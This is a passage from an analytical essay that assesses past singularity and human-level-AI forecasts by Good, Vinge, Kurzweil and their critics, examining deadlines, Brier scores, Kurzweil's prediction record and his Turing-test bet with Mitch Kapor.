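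Good thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He finished the text in May 1964, according to his own note in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, so he was allowing about 36 years. This is nearly a forecast, with a defined event, a deadline and a probability above 50%, but he didn't give an exact probability. No such machine existed by the end of 2000, so his Brier score is worse than 0.25. He was more accurate about the engineering. He expected the machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and today's leading AI systems are neural networks.

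### What Vinge added

Vinge presented his essay at a symposium that NASA sponsored in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he quotes Good's argument and widens its first step. Good needed a machine. Vinge saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence:

- Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, could do the same.
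- The connection between a person and a computer could become so close that the user counted as superhuman.
- Biologists could improve the human brain itself.

He thought the third was probably much easier than building an AI from nothing, because in people, evolution has already solved the hardest problems. He also proposed chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers.

Vinge gave the number of routes as a reason for confidence, but three of the four depend on better computer hardware. If each of those three had an independent 30% chance of succeeding by some date, the chance of at least one success would be 66%. If a shared bottleneck made all three succeed or fail together, the chance would be 30%. The routes are presumably partly dependent, which would put the chance between those two figures.

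Vinge based his window largely on hardware trends. Computer performance had grown steadily for decades, and he extended the curve to the point where machines would match the brain, though nobody knew where that point was. At a workshop in 1992, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that matching hardware was ten to forty years away, which means 2002 to 2032. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while another thought they might be ten billion times too weak. If performance doubled every two years, the first gap would close by about 2012 and the second by about 2058.

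Moravec's range for the hardware is close to Vinge's window, even though Vinge expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, and to arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. If the hardware might not arrive until 2032, it is hard to see why a date after 2030 would surprise him.

Chalmers rejects this method because he thinks the main bottleneck is software, which makes extending a hardware curve a poor guide. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see even human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. Chalmers defends the same argument of Good's that Vinge relies on, but Vinge would be surprised if human-level AI had still not arrived in 2031.

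Vinge also added the claim that prediction fails beyond the threshold. He said that science-fiction writers had noticed this first. They had once set their strangest futures millions of years ahead, but now they felt "an opaque wall across the future" quite close by. He applied this limit unevenly. In the essay's abstract, he predicts that the human era will end shortly after superhuman intelligence becomes possible, which is a prediction about what happens beyond the threshold. His wording, "the human era will be ended", is much more specific than a claim that the old rules would stop applying, which Vinge could say was all he meant.

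### Four statements about timing

The best-known date in the essay is not the window. Vinge wrote about timing in four places, and they don't agree.

| Statement | Deadline | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People will have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" within thirty years | March 2023 | Missed, on any ordinary reading of "means" |
| The creation of greater-than-human intelligence will occur during the next thirty years | March 2023 | Missed |
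| He will be surprised if it happens before 2005 or after 2030 | End of 2030 | Open |
| He would be more comfortable viewing these events from a thousand years away "instead of twenty" | About 2013 | A passing remark, and too early |

Vinge added the calendar years because of a remark by the writer Charles Platt, who had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. "Within thirty years" means by 1993 if someone says it in 1963, but by 2023 if someone says it in 1993, so enthusiasts can keep repeating the phrase without contradicting themselves. Vinge called this a "relative-time ambiguity" and avoided it by naming specific years.

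His correction also changed the prediction. It moved the deadline from 2023, thirty years after 1993, to 2030, and it replaced "will occur" with the weaker "I'll be surprised if".

The window is probably the better guide to Vinge's considered view, since he expressly offered it as the more specific version. The abstract has had more readers. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* opens with it, for example, while Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), a shorter version of the essay, omits the abstract and keeps the window. The window doesn't replace the abstract's prediction, so anyone who notes that the window is still open should also note that the abstract's prediction failed.

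The first half of Vinge's prediction was correct, since no superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005. This was easy to predict, although Good had thought such a machine would probably be built in the twentieth century.

### The window as a probability

Vinge wrote that he would be "surprised" if the event fell outside the window, but he gave no probability, and he died in 2024, so nobody can ask him for one. If he meant a 90% chance that the event would fall inside the window, his Brier score will be 0.01 if it does and 0.81 if it doesn't. At 80%, the scores would be 0.04 and 0.64.

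Assigning a probability to the window also lets us calculate what someone who still relies on it should believe now. Suppose the probability inside the window was spread evenly over its 26 years, the rest was split equally between earlier and later dates, and the event hasn't happened by the end of 2026. If Vinge meant 90%, about 14 percentage points belong to the four remaining years and 5 to the years after 2030, so the chance of an arrival by the end of 2030 is 14 out of 19, or about 73%. The same calculation gives 55% if he meant 80%, and 24% if he meant 50%.

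The result depends even more on how we treat Vinge's remark that maybe the Singularity "won't happen at all". He didn't say whether he counted that possibility among the outcomes that would surprise him. If the 90% applies only if the Singularity eventually happens, and he gave a 20% chance that it never would, the 73% falls to about 32%.

These figures show only how much people who accept Vinge's window can still disagree. One person could give a 73% chance for the next four years and another 32%. The figures are not estimates of what will happen, because they are not based on any evidence about AI since 1993.

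### The signs he told people to watch for

Unlike most people who predict a date for the Singularity, Vinge listed symptoms that should appear as it approached and others that should appear if it was not coming.

Vinge expected automation to replace "higher and higher level jobs" until true technological unemployment arrived. His examples of automation in 1993 included symbolic mathematics programs, which spare people low-level drudgery. Automation in mathematics has since moved beyond routine algebra, and in November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859.

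The evidence on employment is weaker. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, 2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The shortfall came from a lack of hiring rather than from layoffs, and the study names AI only as a possible cause. The rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs since April 2023, so this is some way from what Vinge described.

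Vinge also thought that ideas would spread faster and that even radical ones would quickly become commonplace. His evidence was his own impression that new ideas had taken decades to enter the culture when he started writing but took only eighteen months by 1993, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. There is no agreed measure of how fast ideas spread. The idea of an intelligence explosion has itself spread slowly among academics, since Chalmers was still complaining of their resistance to it 45 years after Good's paper.

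Another symptom was a worry Vinge had heard from comic-book writers about how to impress readers once ordinary technology could produce everything visible. Image and video generators have made that worry common among illustrators and film-makers.

Vinge's main sign that no Singularity was coming was that hardware would level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the growing complexity of chip design. Hardware did not level off then. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) reports that the number of transistors on the best circuits grew from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. He adds that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade and that most of the others think it has already ended. If they are right, hardware is levelling off about twenty years later than Vinge's sign required.

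On balance, the signs slightly favour Vinge's prediction. A sign is strong evidence only if it would be unlikely were the prediction wrong, and the automation of skilled work would also appear if AI became extremely useful and then stopped improving. Vinge also gave no levels or dates for his signs, except for the hardware, so it is hard to say what would have counted as their absence.

The Riemann proof also exposes a gap in Vinge's definition. It doesn't meet Good's definition, which requires a machine to surpass people at *every* intellectual activity. It might meet Vinge's third route, in which a person and a machine together count as superhuman, since such a team has now done what no unaided person could. Yet Vinge wrote in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test, and he didn't think the event had already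 happened. He also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like a human's running very fast, from a "strong" kind that differs from people as people differ from dogs, but he never said which would settle his bet.

### Would the machines keep improving?

Chalmers restated Good's argument as separate premises, so that an opponent has to say which one is wrong. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that if there is AI there will soon be AI+, and that if there is AI+ there will soon be AI++. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", and he counts disasters, a lack of desire to continue, and active prevention as defeaters. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each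 of the others.

The middle step depends on how people build the first AI. Parents already create human-level intelligence, but they can't refine the method to produce geniuses. Copying a brain more accurately wouldn't make the copy cleverer either. But researchers can usually improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer. Today's systems come from machine learning, so the step looks stronger than it did in 2010.

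Vinge's prediction for 2005 to 2030 requires only AI+, or AI more intelligent than humans. Thorstad disputes the intelligence explosion, which is the later step from AI+ to the far more intelligent AI++. He is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. Even if all his objections succeed, superhuman intelligence could still arrive in 2029. The objections cast doubt on the claim that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

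The last step assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In support, he suggests that Turing's design ability was only fairly slightly greater than an average person's, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one point on a curve, taken from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also objects that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still couldn't have designed a computer. Both replies are good. The example shows that large returns are possible, but it is little evidence of what the returns would be by the fiftieth redesign.

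Thorstad's positive argument is that ideas become harder to find because the easier ones are found first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by spending far more on research.

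Those semiconductor figures are less damaging than they look. In the equation from the previous section, β measured how quickly ideas become harder to find, and growth ran away if β was below 1. To keep transistor counts growing at a steady percentage rate, research effort has to rise in proportion to the count raised to the power β. At one doubling every two years, the count doubled 21.5 times in those 43 years while effort rose eighteenfold, so

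$$18 = \left(2^{21.5}\right)^{\beta}, \qquad \beta \approx 0.19$$

That is far below 1. Diminishing returns would have been much too weak to prevent runaway growth if research effort had grown as fast as the transistor count. Research effort grew more slowly because transistors don't do research, and the dispute is over whether AI systems can.

*Rebooting the singularity* (2025), which Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought wrote with a co-author, answers Thorstad partly with a model of this kind. It needs an assumption about how much a crowd of artificial researchers can achieve. Suppose that n copies of an AI do the work of n^γ researchers, and that the number of copies grows in proportion to the technology A. Then

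$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1+\gamma-\beta}$$

and growth runs away if γ is greater than β. Davidson and his co-author take γ to be about 1. A reader objected online that identical copies share the same blind spots, so that a laboratory staffed by one researcher's clones would be a "groupthink factory". The co-author replied that clones could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring humans has to settle for weaker and weaker candidates. The reply is plausible for ten copies and less so for a million.

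The measurements don't settle whether the runaway would happen. Progress in software would speed up if the returns to research are above 1 and slow down if they are below 1. The paper cites an estimate for linear programming, a common type of optimisation problem, with a 90% range from 0.82 to 2.42. This evidence suggests the runaway is more likely than not, but it covers only one narrow field.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. But those ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers had anticipated this difficulty, noting that his argument can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another. He suggested setting intelligence aside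 and asking whether some ability, such as programming, can be used to improve itself, and which other abilities rise with it. On that approach, the Riemann proof is relevant to the explosion only to the extent that skill at mathematics correlates with skill at designing AI, which researchers have begun to measure directly.

Bottlenecks are the more serious objection. If programmers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and the last tenth not at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Designing AI requires experiments, and making hardware requires mines, factories and power stations. A tenfold acceleration would still be extraordinary, but far from infinite.

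Chalmers thinks that if anything prevents the explosion, it will most likely be that people or the machines don't want it or stop it. Vinge had considered this and dismissed it, because he thought advances in automation were so valuable that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, told Chalmers much the same. Competition makes prevention hard, but Vinge's arguments don't establish his claim that the Singularity will happen if it can.

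### Is it a religious belief?

Other critics examine the believers rather than the argument. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, finds three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought in popular books on robotics and AI: alienation from the world as it is, longing for a heavenly new one, and the expectation that people will take on purified bodies to live there. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, extends this reading to more recent technologists. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot compares mind uploading with the resurrection of the dead, and suggests that fear of death makes both ideas attractive.

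Vinge fits this pattern only in part. He discussed immortality and a possible golden age, and ended his paper with a line from the physicist Freeman Dyson about God. But he did not long for the event. He listed human extinction among the possible results and thought it might not be the most frightening one.

In 2012, the logician Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors made the sharper charge that believers in the Singularity have neither a proof nor adequate empirical evidence, and are therefore fideists, people who believe on faith alone. Vinge answered that pure reasoning is of little use outside mathematics, and that planners have to consider several scenarios and watch for symptoms. This is a fair defence of anticipating the Singularity, but it doesn't explain why he would be surprised if it came after 2030.

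Neither Proudfoot nor Bringsjord concludes that the Singularity won't happen, and they are right not to, because a belief can be comforting, resemble an old story and still be true. But if people hold the belief for comfort, its popularity isn't evidence for it, and we have to judge it by the arguments and measurements.

The resemblance to doomsday predictions could bear on whether Vinge's prediction is true, because it supplies a base rate. Among the dated doomsday predictions that Shendruk counted, every one whose date has passed has failed. That record should make anyone cautious about a prediction that the human era will end, though it is biased, since nobody would be left to count a correct prediction of the end of the world. It is also much weaker evidence about the arrival of a superhuman machine, which is better compared with other dated predictions about technology.

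Good was a Bayesian, a statistician who starts with a probability and revises it as evidence comes in. According to Gizmodo, he gave the existence of God a small positive probability, because if he had been 100% certain that God did not exist, he could not have changed his mind even if God had appeared. By the same reasoning, belief in the Singularity is a matter of faith if no evidence could lower it. Vinge's belief was not quite like that, because he said he would be surprised if the Singularity came after 2030. If 2030 ends without superhuman intelligence, people who cite his window can reduce their confidence, or they can decide that a mathematician working with an AI already counted as superhuman intelligence.

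## Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045

Vinge used a hardware trend to predict a 25-year window, and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same kind of trend to predict two specific years. Kurzweil expects AI to "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029. By 2045, he expects people to have multiplied their intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with machines, an event he calls the Singularity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes both predictions.

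Kurzweil has also published well over a hundred dated predictions about ordinary technology. Most of the dates have passed, so outsiders can check how accurate he was, which they can do for few other singularity writers.

### From computing per dollar to 2029

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that people use each generation of technology to build the next, so progress is exponential. Successful technologies also attract more investment, so the growth rate itself rises. His main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, ranked by how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. That figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

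Kurzweil also applies his law of accelerating returns to progress in general, which makes it much harder to check. He thought the rate of progress was doubling every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He seems to have counted every year of a decade at the rate reached at its end, since a smooth doubling gives about 14,800 years. The difference hardly matters, because nobody knows how to measure a year of progress.

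Computing per dollar can at least be measured, but Kurzweil had to add several assumptions to predict human-level AI from it.

One is the computing power of a brain. In 1999 he multiplied a hundred trillion connections between neurons by 200 calculations a second for each, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. His 2005 book settled on 10¹⁶. Nobody knows whether a connection does the work of one calculation or a thousand, and a thousandfold error would move the date by ten doublings. (Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, gives Kurzweil's 1999 threshold as a trillion operations a second. That can't be what produced 2029, because a supercomputer had already passed a trillion in 1996.)

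Kurzweil's dates also assume that computing power per dollar would keep growing on trend. In 2005 he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second by about 2020. Two of Nvidia's new gaming cards cost about $1,400 in 2020, or roughly $1,000 in 2005 dollars. Together they performed about 6 × 10¹³ calculations a second, around 1/170 of what he expected. With the lower-precision arithmetic that AI systems can use, they still fell short by a factor of about 20.

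Software is the largest gap, because a computer as powerful as a brain still has to be programmed before it can do anything intelligent. Kurzweil expected scientists to scan the brain in ever finer detail, work out its methods and copy them, and he allowed most of the 2020s for this. The price of computing can't be used to estimate how long such work takes.

AI developers instead trained neural networks, which are only loosely modelled on the brain, on enormous amounts of text, and they spent billions of dollars on computing where Kurzweil had assumed a thousand. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, he will have been right about the year even though the hardware came late and the software was developed differently than he expected. He would deserve credit for expecting abundant computing to matter so much, which many AI researchers doubted in 1999, but getting the exact year right would be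 due in good part to luck.

### Why 2045?

An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so it can't produce a date the way von Foerster's equation did. Kurzweil agrees that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", and he describes the Singularity as the "nearly vertical phase" of the growth. But where an exponential looks steep depends on how the chart is drawn. The same curve looks nearly vertical in the 1990s on a chart that ends in 2001, and flat until the 2090s on one that ends in 2100. Kurzweil also rejects Vinge's opaque wall, since he believes people can say meaningful things about life after the Singularity. His version is therefore closest to the school that Yudkowsky calls accelerating change.

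The year comes from a multiplication in the 2005 book. If a brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second, ten billion people perform 10²⁶. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy that much by the mid-2040s. If the world then spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, each year's purchases come to

$$\frac{10^{12}}{10^{3}} \times 10^{26} = 10^{35} = 10^{9} \times 10^{26}$$

calculations a second, or a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He judged that this would be a profound enough change to deserve the name.

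Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends on his choice of a billion as the threshold. Going from 10¹⁶ calculations for $1,000 in 2020 to 10²⁶ in 2045 takes 33 doublings, or one about every nine months. At that rate, a threshold of a million would have given a date around 2037 or 2038, and a trillion would have given the early 2050s. The calculation also treats the amount of computing as the amount of intelligence, although a million copies of a mediocre program are not obviously as capable as one good program. And it can't show that people will merge with the machines, which is part of Kurzweil's definition of the singularity.

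### Do the curves level off?

Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a business forecaster, objected that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. The growth of sunflowers, epidemics and new product sales follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens. Kurzweil used Modis's list of historical milestones as evidence that major changes were arriving faster and faster, but Modis thought the list fitted the lower half of an S-curve just as well.

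The mathematics favours Modis on one point. The standard S-curve is

$$X(t) = \frac{M}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_m)}}$$

where M is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t_m is the date at which X reaches half the ceiling. The growth rate at any moment is r(1 − X/M). When X has reached a tenth of its ceiling, growth has slowed by only a tenth, and the curve lies just 10% below a true exponential. On a chart like Kurzweil's, which covers many powers of ten, nobody could see the difference. A good exponential fit is therefore weak evidence that the ceiling is far away.

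Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but he argues that when one levels off, another takes over. Computing passed through five technologies, which he calls paradigms: mechanical calculators, electrical relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The price of a calculation fell throughout. In 2001 he predicted that Moore's law would end "no later than the year 2019" and that a sixth paradigm would carry on from there.

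This argument is a good reason to think that progress in computing need not end with Moore's law, but it is less reliable as a law. Four successful transitions to a new technology make a fifth likely, but we can't infer from them how soon the next technology will arrive or how much it will add. Progress across a series of S-curves can also flatten if each new technology arrives later or adds less than the one before.

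It is also hard to say whether the sixth paradigm has replaced the fifth. Kurzweil expected circuits built from carbon nanotubes to be common by 2019, and they weren't. Chip makers turned instead to processors that do thousands of simple calculations at once, which were originally used to draw video games and now run AI. These could count as the sixth paradigm, or as more of the fifth, since they are still silicon integrated circuits. If a lull can always be described as the wait for the next paradigm, the general law is nearly impossible to refute. Its numerical predictions are easier to test. So far, computing per dollar has kept growing, though more slowly than Kurzweil predicted, and there is no sign yet of Modis's ceiling.

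### Five grades for one futurist

Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, describes life in 2009, 2019 and 2029. In 2010 he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009. He called 115 entirely correct and another 12 "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off. That gave him 127 out of 147, or 86%, a figure his admirers still quote.

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the book's account of 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through a website that awarded points for good works, rated them separately. In 2020 he repeated the exercise for 2019, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers who made 3,078 judgements. The programmer Dan Luu, who compared Kurzweil with other futurists, used a list of predictions on Wikipedia and required outcomes to match the predictions much more closely.

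| Grader | Predictions | Share judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% |
| Website volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | about 24% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list, various dates | 7% |

The volunteers' figures include statements they called "weakly true". They found about half of the 2019 statements plainly false. All the graders agreed exactly on five statements, each of which they rated "false".

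The two volunteer groups for 2009 used the same statements and scale, so the 12-point gap between them comes from differences between the assessors. Such differences alone can't explain the 44-point gap between Kurzweil and the more lenient group. Luu's figure isn't directly comparable with the others because it is based on a different list and different rules.

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. He argued that even 30% accuracy was far better than chance. A reader asked how to calculate chance here, and nobody had a good answer. Most random statements about the future are absurd, so it is easy to do better than them. The useful comparison is with what other informed people expected in 1999, but nobody collected those expectations in a form that could be graded alongside the book.

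Kurzweil gave no probabilities, so these percentages can't be turned into a real Brier score. But we can calculate the score for a hypothetical reader who used his 86% as the probability of every statement about 2019. Excluding undecided verdicts, about 27% of the statements were right, so the reader's Brier score would be 0.54. This is much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by assigning 50% to every statement.

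### Three predictions, and why people grade them differently

Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of the volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, then wondered whether that was fair. Kurzweil gets one out of two if the halves count separately, but zero or perhaps half a mark if they count as one prediction.

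Splitting Kurzweil's predictions into separate statements can also lower his score. If three statements depend on a fourth that turned out wrong, a grader who counts them separately records four misses instead of one. Many of his statements are correlated, such as those about chips in laptops, chips in supercomputers and programs that need fast chips.

Kurzweil also wrote that by 2009 people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. This was nearly right for some people if every processor in a phone, watch and pair of wireless earphones counts as a computer, but badly wrong if only whole devices count. "Typically" is also ambiguous. Readers of Armstrong's results complained that Kurzweil seemed to call a thing common once it was on sale somewhere. Even "computers are embedded in clothing" could mean most clothing, some clothing or a laboratory prototype.

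Kurzweil expected that by 2019 people would be "beginning" to have relationships with automated personalities and to use them as companions, teachers, caretakers and lovers. Companion chatbots were on sale by then, so a generous grader could accept the word "beginning", but a stricter one would reject it because almost nobody was doing this. By 2026 the prediction was clearly true, at least for companions and teachers.

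That makes it a late hit, the kind of prediction graders disagree about most. One of Armstrong's readers pointed out that Kurzweil had predicted a turning point for solar power around 2010 and that solar power matched the price of grid electricity in Spain in 2012, and said it was petty to call the prediction wrong. That is fair for someone who wants to know roughly where technology is heading, but two years might matter quite a lot to someone who had to decide in 2005 whether to build a power station. Kurzweil counts 12 near misses as correct, which raises his score from 78% to 86%.

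Most of Kurzweil's predictions stay true once they become true, so his score can only rise as the years pass, and almost any prediction would count as correct if given enough extra time. Some come true for unrelated reasons. He predicted that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely by 2019, which was false that year but true for a while in 2020 because of the pandemic.

A reader who returned to the 2009 grades in 2020 found that Kurzweil had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but had been much more accurate about software. Speech recognition, machine translation in ordinary conversation and glasses that caption speech had all come true by then or were close. Nobody extending the trends in speech and translation software in 1999 would have expected them so soon. The nanotube chips were not close to arriving. He did worst on virtual reality, which he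 expected people to use routinely to communicate by 2019, through displays in glasses and contact lenses.

AI has since widened this difference. Several software predictions that were false or doubtful in 2019 are now plainly true, some five years late, but AI has not helped his predictions about nanotubes. A fair record would show both whether a prediction was true by its stated date and how late it came true. Such delays also bear on the dates still to come. If Kurzweil is usually ten years early, human-level AI arrives in 2039 and the Singularity in 2055. If things usually take twice as long as he thinks, counting from the publication of the books in which he made the predictions, the years are 2059 and 2085. His software record supports a smaller correction to 2029. The Singularity of 2045 depends on brain implants and tiny machines in the body, where his record gives much less reason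 for confidence.

Anyone can check the 86% by comparing Kurzweil's grades with the sentences he graded, so explaining it doesn't require a theory of how believers react when a date passes. The usual authority for such a theory is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), which is now poor evidence that people generally reinterpret failed predictions, though some do. In it, the psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues described a small American group that expected a flood, and rescue by flying saucer, in December 1954. According to the book, when neither came, the members decided that their faith had saved the world and began seeking converts. In 2025 Thomas Kelly published a study of Festinger's newly opened papers that contradicts this account. The group had been seeking converts well before the date, most members soon gave up the belief, and the researchers who had secretly joined the group had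 influenced events themselves.

### The bet with Mitch Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil put money on a narrower version of his claim. Mitch Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, bet him that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges hold typed conversations with people and with a machine and try to tell which is which. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and it goes to a charity of the winner's choice. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

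Turing left out most of the details, such as how long the conversations should last. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, fills them in:

- There are three human judges and four candidates, one computer and three people whom the judges don't know.
- Each judge interviews each candidate by text for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in a single trial. A session has at least three trials.
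- The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
- The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.
- Kurzweil wins if a computer does both before the end of 2029. Otherwise Kapor wins.

A committee of three settles the remaining details. Each man names one member, and those two choose the third. Either man, or another committee member, can call for a session early if they pay for it.

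Kurzweil's bet nearly meets the standard for a forecast. It defines the event, sets a clear deadline and leaves the decision to people other than him. It lacks only a stated probability, but the even stakes suggest that he puts his chance of winning above 50%, since the bet would not make sense for him otherwise.

The rules don't specify how many of the trials the computer has to pass. This matters because the ranking of a machine indistinguishable from a person would be a matter of luck. It would fail that part up to half the time, as would any of the three people if they were graded the same way. The rules also define a human as someone whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machines, even external ones. A strict reading could exclude anyone who relies on a chatbot, so the committee may have trouble finding judges by 2029.

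In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old boy, had passed the Turing test. Accepting the claim would have supported Kurzweil's prediction, but he talked to the chatbot himself, found it lacking and published the transcript. He said he expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

Today's systems are far better. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, reported that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual person. But those conversations lasted five minutes, and two hours with a determined judge is a much harder test. Kapor originally argued that a machine without a body or a childhood couldn't learn from reading what being human is like. Systems trained mostly on text have got much further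 than one would expect from that argument.

The bet is still open. Barnett (2020) posted the question on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, and in October 2025 the combined forecast gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. A related Metaculus question, about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, had a median date of May 2029, which implies a chance not far above one half that an AI will pass by the end of that year. The gap between the two forecasts shows how much a forecast can depend on the test's exact rules.

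A win for Kurzweil also wouldn't quite establish his larger claim, that AI will be able to do "everything that any human being can do". The test is for resemblance to a person, so an AI could do most things better than people and still fail because it answered a hard mathematics question instantly. It could also pass while being unable to run a laboratory or mend a boiler. The larger claim sets a much higher standard than two hours of typed conversation, but Kurzweil gives 2029 as the date for both.

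### What Kurzweil says now, and what Quiggin says has been postponed

Kurzweil has kept his dates but has in effect lowered his target for 2045. In September, ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026) reported that he stands by human-level AI in about 2029 and the Singularity by 2045. He now speaks of increasing human intelligence a millionfold by 2045, where he used to say a billionfold. On his old trend of a doubling every nine months, that thousandfold difference equals about seven and a half years of growth. In November, in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he named no year and said that putting language and purpose into machines was "a way of us expanding who we are".

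In Kurzweil's predictions about ageing, by contrast, the target has stayed the same and the date has moved later. The target is the point at which medicine adds at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. In 2001 he expected to reach it within ten years, reasoning that life expectancy was already rising by almost half a year each year. Luu notes that the true figure in the United States was about 0.2 years. By 2016 Kurzweil was saying 2029, and *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (Gefen, 2026) gives his current date as around 2032, about 21 years later than the date he gave 25 years earlier. Most of the treatments he is counting on are still in cell studies, animal trials or early human research.

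Kurzweil has not postponed the Singularity, which was 40 years away when he published the date of 2045 in 2005 and is 19 years away now. In the subtitle of *The Singularity has been postponed*, posted on 19 October, the economist John Quiggin (2026) compares superhuman AI with fusion power, the technology that is always 20 years away. The joke suits the ageing prediction fairly well, but not the Singularity. Apart from its new title and short introduction, the post is a review of Kurzweil's 2005 book that first appeared as Crooked Timber's *Singularity draft review* (2005), so it contains no evidence from the past two decades of AI.

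Some of Quiggin's review has aged well. He observed that technology was advancing quickly in computing and slowly almost everywhere else. His copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to reach Australia, about as long as a steamship would have needed in his great-grandfather's day, and Americans were spending more time in their cars than a generation earlier. He doubted that biotechnology had produced anything in decades to compare with penicillin or the Pill. Kurzweil's mixed record on hardware and biology is consistent with this view. Quiggin was too cautious about chips, though. He reported that the industry could foresee perhaps a hundredfold increase in computing power, and transistor counts had grown by more than that by 2022.

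His most useful argument is about demand. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, where he posted the same review again on 29 November with a new introduction, Quiggin asks how much more computing people buy as it gets cheaper. Let p be the price of a calculation, and suppose that the quantity people buy is proportional to p^(−ε), where ε is the elasticity of demand. Total spending on computing is price times quantity, so

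$$\text{spending} \propto p^{\,1-\varepsilon}$$

If the elasticity ε is exactly 1, spending on computing stays the same however far its price falls. If the price falls a thousandfold, spending doubles with an elasticity of 1.1 and halves with an elasticity of 0.9. If prices keep falling forever, computing's share of the economy grows towards 100% when ε is above 1 and shrinks towards zero when ε is below 1. Quiggin says the elasticity has been close to 1 for decades, so that information technology has kept a roughly constant share of the economy while its power grew enormously.

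This exposes an assumption in Kurzweil's chart that Modis's objection doesn't address. Even if computing per dollar keeps doubling for the rest of the century, the chart can't be used to predict how much of life will change, because that depends on what people still want that computers can't provide. Quiggin sees two possible outcomes. Superintelligent agents could push demand up so fast that AI takes over the economy. Or AI could transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave most others much as they were, in which case most of the money invested in data centres would be lost. He finds the second a little more plausible at the moment but says no one can tell for sure. If the second happens, Kurzweil could win his 2029 bet with Kapor and still be wrong about 2045.

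## AI researchers' predictions of human-level AI since the 1950s

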